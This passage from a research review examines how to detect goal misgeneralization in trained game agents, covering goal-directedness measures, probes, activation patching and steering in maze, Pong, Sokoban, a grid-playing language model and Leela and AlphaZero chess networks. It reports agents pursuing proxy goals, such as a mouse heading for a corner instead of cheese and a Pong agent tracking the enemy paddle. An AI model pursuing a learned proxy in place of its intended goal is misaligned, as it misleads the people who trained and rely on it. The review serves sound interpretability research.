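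They also prove that if a program's moves affect an outcome only through some intermediate result, the program's score for the intermediate result is at least as high as its score for the outcome. In chess, for example, moves affect the result only through the positions they lead to, so a program that plays purely to win will also seem to pursue certain final positions. A high score for a subgoal is therefore not enough to show that the program values it for its own sake. The tester also needs a situation in which the subgoal no longer helps the program win.

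### Comparing a policy with random goals

A tester with no candidate goal can still ask whether a policy looks like the pursuit of some goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Their measure is the ratio

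G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In a world with two rooms, a player can stay or change rooms at every step. There are four policies, so random choice produces each with probability 1/4. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. "Settle in room A" and "settle in room B" are each best half the time, so both have a ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, or 2. "Always stay" and "always change rooms" are never best, so both have a ratio of 0.

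Larger worlds have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on an equal mixture of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from a random reward, the ratio is c / (1 − c) by Bayes' rule, so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. In tests on random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies with higher ratings stayed less often. Another version draws rewards that are zero in most places, which favours simpler goals.

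The ratio can help detect a loss of skill, but it doesn't show which goal a policy pursues. In the two-room world, a player that settles in the wrong room gets the same ratio as one that settles in the right room.

### Do game programs have goals at all?

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to the claim that a chess program tries to win. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't protest its opponent's illegal moves, set traps for weak players or look for more games to win. The post accepts that, among legal chess moves, the program does optimize winning or some proxy for it. But it argues that many objectives look like "trying to win" on the board, that only a few of them would also look like it in the wider world, and that training on chess doesn't favour those few.

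A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on an essay the post criticizes, replied that chess systems are safe because they can do so little, not because they lack goals. The post's author answered that a goal should have a simple description that predicts behaviour, and that "trying to win" stops predicting behaviour outside the game.

By that standard, a chess program can have a goal on the board, and the tests for a wrong goal cover only goals of that kind. Whether a network plays for mate or for captures concerns only how it chooses among legal moves. The post gives a good reason not to extend this conclusion to systems that can do more than choose a move. One of its examples also applies within chess. A player that wanted to win as often as possible would set traps for weak opponents. If a program trained by self-play doesn't, "winning against an equal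 opponent" may describe its goal better than "winning".

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their cases, behaviour cannot reveal the goal. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move serves the goal of reaching the black hole equally well. These cases seem less damaging than they first appear, because a tester can choose a different situation. A goal-directedness score of zero in these cases correctly indicates that the behaviour gives no evidence of the goal.

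Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each of these goals has more specific versions, just as "win within 100 moves" is a more specific version of "win". A tester can distinguish any two of these goals with a suitable position, but no finite set of positions can rule out every more specific version, so the tester can only choose among the goals they have listed.

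Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes a single agent. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large. Chess has the same structure. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the opponent and treating it as part of the environment, but the result then applies only to play against that opponent.

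*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The ten-step walk to the wall supports this doubt, because its classification depended on the list of devices. Orseau and colleagues themselves treat agency as relative to the observer. In this view, a goal is a description that predicts behaviour better than stated alternatives, and "this network plays for captures" can still predict the network's next move correctly or incorrectly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

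### Bad planning as a rival explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a problem that goes to the heart of telling a wrong goal from incompetence. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. For every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two. A network that takes the knight and gives stalemate could fit any of these descriptions:

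- It values captures and plans well.
- It values winning but systematically misjudges captures.
- It wants to avoid captures but always chooses the worst move for that purpose.

If each description fits the network's whole policy, watching more games can't distinguish between them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest descriptions are empty, such as a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed moves. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the moves unchanged and adds hardly any complexity. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on the player being human.

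The measures for game programs avoid the problem by assuming a planner, a player that chooses good moves for its goal and makes mistakes at random. If the network plays this way, a long run of captures that cause stalemate is strong evidence that it isn't trying to win. But trained networks may make systematic mistakes. A network that plays to win but has never learned that stalemate is a draw would also take the knight.

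A tester can narrow the possibilities by varying why the proxy fails. In some positions the capture should cause stalemate, and in others it should let the opponent give mate on the next move. A network that only misunderstands stalemate would decline the second kind of capture if it normally notices such threats, while a network that puts captures first would still take the piece. The theorem still allows for a planner that makes a separate mistake in each case, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each kind of position the tester adds.

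### What the tester has to supply

A tester who hadn't thought of captures would see only a program that keeps drawing won positions, and might conclude that it plays poorly. MacDermott and colleagues reduce the need to guess the right goal by searching over many possible goals at once, for example every goal that a small neural network can express. The tester still has to choose what the goals can refer to. The search will miss a preference for captures if the goals can refer only to the final result. But if they can refer to the program's own moves, any program that always plays the same move in the same position gets the maximum score. The search may also miss the best-fitting goal, so a low score doesn't prove that no goal fits well.

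The tester also has to choose how much weight to give each goal and device before the test. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every possible device by the length of the shortest program for it. One such program could work out the best moves for any goal, so a device could imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra program length, however long the trajectory. Penalizing devices for computing time avoids this but may make almost everything look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They also describe a version in which the goal can change partway through a trajectory. Langosco and colleagues left this version out, but it might suit their agent that collected keys first and opened the last chests afterwards.

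The experimenters could work out the best route to every possible goal on the small grid, but the calculations grow quickly. For more complex games, Langosco and colleagues consider training a network on each possible objective and recording how it plays, which they call intractable. Each of their video-game agents took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so even 400 objectives, with one training run each, would take 12,000 hours.

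A test that predicts a program's play in one set of positions may also fail to predict it in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of its world and derive limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. So a chess network that takes every piece offered in simple endgames might play differently on a crowded board, and only tests on crowded boards would show whether "plays for captures" still describes it.

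## Looking for the goal inside the network

A tester who only watches a program play needs a position where the proxy and the real goal favor different moves, and has to guess the proxy to construct such a position. Inspecting the network might help with both problems. If a chess network's choice of move depended heavily on the number of enemy pieces and hardly at all on the safety of the enemy king, someone who could read the calculation might predict the network's mistakes before it made any.

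A goal is hard to find inside a network because nothing there is labeled. For each position, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in successive layers between the input and the output. To look for a goal among them, researchers mainly use probes, activation patching and steering.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small, separate model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations g, and labels each position with that fact, such as whether White can safely take a piece. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and gives that answer the score w_k · g. It predicts the answer with the highest score. The researcher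 then tests how often the probe is right on new positions.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on input B and saves some of its activations, then runs it on input A, replaces the same activations with the saved ones, and lets the network finish. Suppose A and B differ only in where a coin lies. If the patched network, running on A, moves towards the coin's location in B, the replaced activations must help carry information about the coin's location to the choice of move.

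In steering, the researcher sets some activations to chosen values or adds a list of numbers v to them:

g′ = g + α · v

Here α sets the strength of the change. The list v can be a probe's weights, or the difference between the network's activations on two inputs. The researcher then observes how the program plays with this change, without retraining it.

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods, such as interventions.

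### Cheese and corner in one network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied patching and steering to a network with a known wrong goal. The network controls the mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. Langosco's group had trained 15 versions, which differed in the size of the area in the upper right corner where the cheese could be. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the version trained with an area of 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

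The researchers first watched the mouse play 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training area and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The versions trained with areas of one square or 2 by 2 squares did not pursue cheese far from the corner, probably because heading for the corner earned them nearly all the reward, while a mouse that had to search 25 squares gained more from recognizing the cheese.

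Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would go for the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short. The effect of the last distance is surprising because only the walking distance affects how soon the mouse gets the reward. Cheese that is close on the screen may attract the mouse even when the route is long, though Mini and colleagues were less confident of this effect than of the effect of walking distance.

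About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked through pictures of these channels and found 11 with high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

To test whether the network used these channels, they patched in values from other mazes. If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, such values changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, while values from mazes with cheese in a different place changed it in 40%. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carried something else.

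A second comparison gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured the average change in move probabilities over every open square and added a control with 11 channels chosen at random:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Even when the cheese was in the same place, patching the cheese channels disturbed play more than patching the random ones. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest that they may have selected channels that affect moves in general unusually strongly. The average also includes many squares where the mouse doesn't have to choose between cheese and corner, which probably hides part of the effect.

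Steering produced the most striking result. The researchers set a single activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

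where the a's are the t moves on the shortest route to the target and π is the probability of each move. P is therefore the typical probability of a correct step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they altered one activation in channel 55 and 0.695 when they altered all 11 channels.

With a probability of 0.647 at each step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without straying or wasting a move only about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive less directly. The edits worked worst for squares far from the usual route to the upper right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the 11 channels don't capture.

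The researchers also built two steering vectors. One, the cheese vector, is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Subtraction often had the same result as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to remove the information that there is cheese in a particular spot, rather than weaken a general preference for cheese.

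To make the corner vector, they opened a path to the top right corner of the maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Their evidence is stronger for the cheese, because they found channels that track it and redirected the mouse by changing them, but they found no such channels for the corner. The corner vector came from a change in the maze's layout, so it might reflect an open path rather than how strongly the network favours the corner. The study therefore located the intended goal inside the network more clearly than the proxy. The researchers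 also knew from the training set-up which two goals to look for.

### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to build a program whose rules people can read, such as a decision tree. The tree selects each move through a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, so a person can follow the path from the first question to the move.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a previously unknown proxy in the video game *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Their agent received a list of the objects on the screen and relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. They trained a small neural network to play from this list and then converted it into a decision tree. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the enemy's paddle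 and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated.

The researchers then made the enemy's paddle invisible while it kept playing. Their agent dropped to the level of random play, as did ordinary deep networks trained on screen images. Importance maps, which resemble the attribution maps used on CoinRun, had not revealed this weakness. For the ordinary networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing *Pong*.

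In this case, reading the policy suggested the test. But making the enemy's paddle invisible removes the object the agent was following, so a fall to random play could also be a capability failure. Leaving the enemy visible but separating it from the ball is a better way to expose a wrong goal, because the agent could then follow the wrong object skilfully. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version in which the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball, and they cite both versions as reasons to distrust importance maps.

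A decision tree converted from a network may not play as the network does. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, measured how much reward was lost in conversion on five control tasks. The loss was 3.4 standard deviations for small trees and 2.5 for larger ones. Marton's method avoids the conversion by training the tree itself with PPO, so people can read the exact rule the program uses to play.

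Marton used such a tree to look for a wrong goal in DistShift, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the agent solved the task consistently. Each question in the tree is whether a certain object occupies a certain square in the agent's 3-by-3 view. The tree had learned a rule that does not refer to the goal. The agent avoids lava and keeps an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall.

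The rule implies that the agent will fail if the layout changes. When Marton put the goal and the lava in random places, the agent got stuck. After retraining on random layouts, the agent used a new tree to recognize the goal, walk into it and solve the altered levels.

The task was very simple. It had one layout, no opponent and only a few kinds of object, and a tree with at most 255 nodes could solve it. With a single layout, the training lacked the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. Marton uses that term, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. Readable trees also score lower on some harder tasks. In LunarLander, where the program lands a spacecraft, Marton's tree scored −57 and an ordinary network scored 241. A strong chess policy written as a tree would need far more questions than anyone could read.

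### Can people recognize the goal?

An accurate explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with 100 people recruited online. They used *Ms. Pac-Man*, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, but can briefly eat the ghosts after swallowing an energy pill. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible.

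In each question, participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Every participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% |
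| Description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that most influence the next move | 22.5% |

The most useful explanation was a video of the agent's behaviour. Participants did no better than guessing with the maps, which depend on how the network responds to the image. Expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the sign. They did little better than chance on the other three goals.

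Participants were also too confident. When they had read a description of the next move and felt very confident, they were right in 20.8% of 48 answers. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the videos, apart from five answers in the lowest confidence category.

The participants were not specialists, and some found the task or the explanations confusing. Researchers who can run their own probes and interventions would probably do better. But the task was also easier than finding an unknown proxy, because Towers and colleagues gave participants a list of four distinct goals that included the right one. Each agent had also trained on its own reward, so the study did not test whether people could notice that an agent had learned something other than what it was rewarded for.

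### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues tried probes and patching on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys in their grid tests. They recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned about its next move. They then used a probe to predict from these activations whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% correctly. The second probe's top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even on 15-by-15 grids. Its overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers think the model may hold less information about the whole grid after reasoning and more about the next move.

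They also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the probe also makes errors. Between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The activations therefore probably held better information than the probe recovered.

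The patching experiment used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying activations from one grid to the other at one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying them at all layers at once always changed the move when done at the part of the text that represents the grid's squares. This is little evidence of where the model keeps its goal, because overwriting every layer at those squares is almost the same as showing the model the other grid.

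The methods used on the maze network worked only in part on the language model. Changing one activation in the maze network could redirect the agent, but patching a whole layer of the language model at the chosen places in the text had no effect on the move. The relevant information may be spread over several layers, and patching other layers or places might give a different result. The probes also tested for a goal that the prompt had already marked on the grid, and not for the key, so they cannot show whether the model represented the key as something to fetch.

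### Decodable information that does nothing

The main objection to looking for goals with probes is that a feature can be easy to decode without driving behaviour, as the 456 failed interventions illustrate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes several ways this can happen. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the intended feature. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

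Correlated features are a particular problem when researchers use a probe to look for a proxy. A probe trained to detect the coin on ordinary CoinRun levels could learn to detect the end wall beside it and still label every image correctly. To separate the two, researchers need images with the coin away from the wall, so they must already suspect that the wall matters. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can find only concepts that someone has defined well enough to label.

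Experiments outside games confirm that the information a probe can decode from a network may differ from the information that affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding parts changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. The features that best matched the probe's weights were often not those that drove the model's answers. Features selected for how active they were, as well as for their match to the probe, changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often,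 though still in only 17.6% of cases.

Among games, Sokoban provides the strongest answer to the objection. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers. Linear probes predicted from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the agent's network had evidently done most of the computation needed to predict its future moves. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

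The researchers then used the probes' own weights to steer the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the weights for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

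| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights of similar size sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the agent's preference for the short route. The probes' weights did much better in every comparison, and the agent still solved the puzzle. This is hard to explain unless the agent uses the decoded information to choose its moves. Intervention therefore largely answers the objection here, as it did with the cheese channels in the maze.

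However, Bush and colleagues decoded a plan, which is different from a goal. If a similar probe worked on a CoinRun agent, it might show, before the agent moved, a planned route running past a misplaced coin. But on an ordinary level, the planned route would lead to both the coin and the end wall, so the probe would not show which one the agent was heading for.

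## Chess networks: habits, look-ahead and unusual positions

A chess network that took every piece it could would lose many training games, and training would weaken the habit. Subtler habits lose fewer games and can persist. To find them, researchers have tracked how AlphaZero's evaluations changed during training, examined Leela's choice of move at each layer, and tested chess networks on positions that would rarely or never come up in training.

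### Material comes first

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined AlphaZero's network at many points in a training run of one million steps. At each point they tried to predict its value output from six scores that the 2016 version of Stockfish calculates for a position: material, imbalance between types of piece, king safety, mobility, space and threats. They fitted

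v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c is the list of scores, w gives each score a weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. A large weight means that the network's estimate tends to rise with that score.

Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the weights settled near the pieces' conventional values after about 128,000 steps.

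Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's co-authors, compared versions of the program by looking at 100 games from each pairing. The version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated exchanges, and the version from 32,000 steps beat it by winning pieces. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks when its 64,000-step opponent gave up material to make them. By 128,000 steps, the program could better tell which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted the sacrificed piece, defended, and won with the extra material.

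This order fits the idea that a network first learns a feature that is easy to compute and predicts the reward. It also suggests why self-play can correct the network's reliance on such a feature. Once one version learns to give up a rook for a winning attack, the training games contain positions where the side with more material loses.

The value output learns to forecast results, and having more pieces usually improves the chance of winning, so a heavy weight on material doesn't show that the program plays for material. McGrath and colleagues also trained linear probes on the network's layers. In the trained network, Stockfish's material score was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later, as if the network used it for further calculation. But they also report that a simpler difference in piece counts became easier to read with depth, so the probe results don't show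 how directly material affects the output.

The resignation rule used in training could let a mistaken estimate persist. In 80% of the self-play games, a side resigned when the value output gave it an expected score of 5% or less. The recorded result of a resigned game was therefore the network's own forecast. If the network wrongly treated a large material deficit as hopeless, only the 20% of games played to the end could correct it. A side with little more than its king left would usually have resigned before it had a chance of stalemate.

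### Future moves inside Leela

A network that calculates ahead could notice that a capture throws away the win. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), looked for such calculation in a Leela network playing without search. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each side's moves are counted separately. The researchers asked whether the network represents that third move while it is choosing the first.

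The network is a transformer, a design also used for language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check the square where the piece would land for signs of the third move. They used activation patching, replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's, to target what Leela calculates and the weaker network does not.

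Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's landing square and the altered square as well, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a route the information takes. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. Finally, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for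 a probe on an untrained network.

These results come from about 22,500 positions selected from 900,000 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not. They tested only whether Leela represents one good line of play, so they call the result look-ahead rather than search. In a post with the same title, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines but says the paper doesn't show it.

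Jenner also points out that a network could search without representing the objective of winning anywhere, by following promising lines and judging them with many separate rules about chess. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as having an internal objective as well as a search. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have an objective that could be replaced without changing the search. The experiments therefore show part of how the network finds a mate, but they don't identify a goal that drives the search.

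### The argument against learned search

The forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) offers another explanation. Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that works when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. Such a pattern would also make the square of a future move important, but it should fail when the details are unfamiliar, unlike a general procedure.

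The post tests this on 1,895 chess problems, which composers design to be surprising. Each has exactly one winning move for White, and Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half. The post argues that longer mates should have been harder if Leela had calculated the solutions, but Leela solved them more often than short ones. Its estimate of White's chance of winning was about 40% when it chose the right move and about 30% when it didn't, however long the mate was. Even among the solved problems, the estimate fell to nearly zero when White was far behind in material.

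The comparison of long and short mates is weak evidence, because the post suggests that short problems probably have more surprising first moves, which could make them harder even for a network that looks ahead. The win estimates are stronger evidence, because a program that had found a forced mate should estimate a high chance of winning, but the value output followed the material while the policy picked the winning move. As with the CoinRun agent, the critic therefore does not reliably predict what the actor will do.

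One of the look-ahead researchers replied that the problems were probably too hard, so Leela often found a natural-looking first move without seeing why it won. The researchers had removed such cases from their own puzzle set by discarding every puzzle the weaker network solved. The researcher who replied also accepted that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The post acknowledges that its results fit a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead, but it rules out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence covers only one unusual kind of position. The patching experiments show that information about a future move affects Leela's choice in some tactical positions, but nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary games.

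### From captures to sacrifices

A network may find the winning move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined how this happens in the same Leela network. They used the logit lens, which shows the move a network would choose if its calculation stopped after a given layer.

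Each of Leela's 15 layers updates the activations h in two steps:

h′ = norm(α · h + attention(h))

h_next = norm(α · h′ + feed(h′))

The attention step moves information between squares, and the feed-forward step processes the information on each square. "Norm" rescales the result, and α is a fixed number, about 2.34. To see the policy after layer k, the researchers set the attention and feed-forward terms to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. They then passed the activations to the part of the network that turns them into move probabilities.

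They had the resulting policies play one another from 200 standard openings, always choosing the most probable move. With layers numbered from 0, some of the Elo ratings were:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Last layer | 2268 |

Most of the improvement comes early or in the last few layers. The ranking of moves in the middle layers barely correlates with the final ranking, yet the policies read after different layers are about equally certain. The later layers therefore mainly reorder the moves rather than just adding certainty to an early choice.

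In one puzzle, White can force mate in two by sacrificing a knight. The policy favoured queen moves before the first layer, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these moves would have lost, and only the final output put the knight sacrifice first.

A preference for captures in a network's early layers is different from a preference for captures in play, because later layers can override it. It also differs from AlphaZero's early emphasis on material, which appeared over thousands of training steps, whereas the sequence in this puzzle occurs each time the network evaluates the position. The puzzle does show that a strong network can begin with simple habits and still choose a move that gives material away.

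### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, except that Leela's final choice had to be wrong. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This made it less likely that an intermediate layer had found the first move by luck.

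In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Its value output still gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen one in 97.0% of them. In 45.6%, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

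The correct move is a capture in 77.9% of the puzzles. A network that valued captures for their own sake, like the imagined one that takes a knight and causes stalemate, should do well on them. Leela usually makes the opposite error, choosing a low-risk move that captures nothing.

The high share of sacrifices partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had already noticed that removing every puzzle a weak network can solve leaves unusually many sacrifices. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of solved ones. The difference is smaller than one would expect from the headline figure, but still large.

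Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to see whether the calculation had failed. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the same attention number to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network still used information about the future move, but not enough to make the winning move its first choice.

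In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, but the final feed-forward step then put another move ahead of it.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what the later layers favour, the researchers measured how each layer's policy would change a chess score c if it chose the next move:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, s is the current position, s′ is the position after the move, and the sum covers all legal moves. They used Stockfish's scores for the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the enemy king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

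Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against these preferences. They calculated which change in the activations would most affect each score, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added or subtracted it at a chosen layer. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The network then solved 92.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. At one fixed strength, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

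Random changes of similar size helped much less, so the direction of the change matters. The 71.7% figure doesn't show whether steering also makes the network lose correct answers, because the network had failed every puzzle in that set. In the broader set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 new solutions came from the second group, which suggests that steering does more than release solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network would solve more of them even if nothing had suppressed the solutions. Safe play is still the best-supported explanation for the forgotten puzzles, but the experiment doesn't measure how many were forgotten because of it.

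The researchers ran the causal tests on a single network, though they found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks. They also used Stockfish's definitions of safety and threats, which may not match anything Leela computes.

### What tree search repairs

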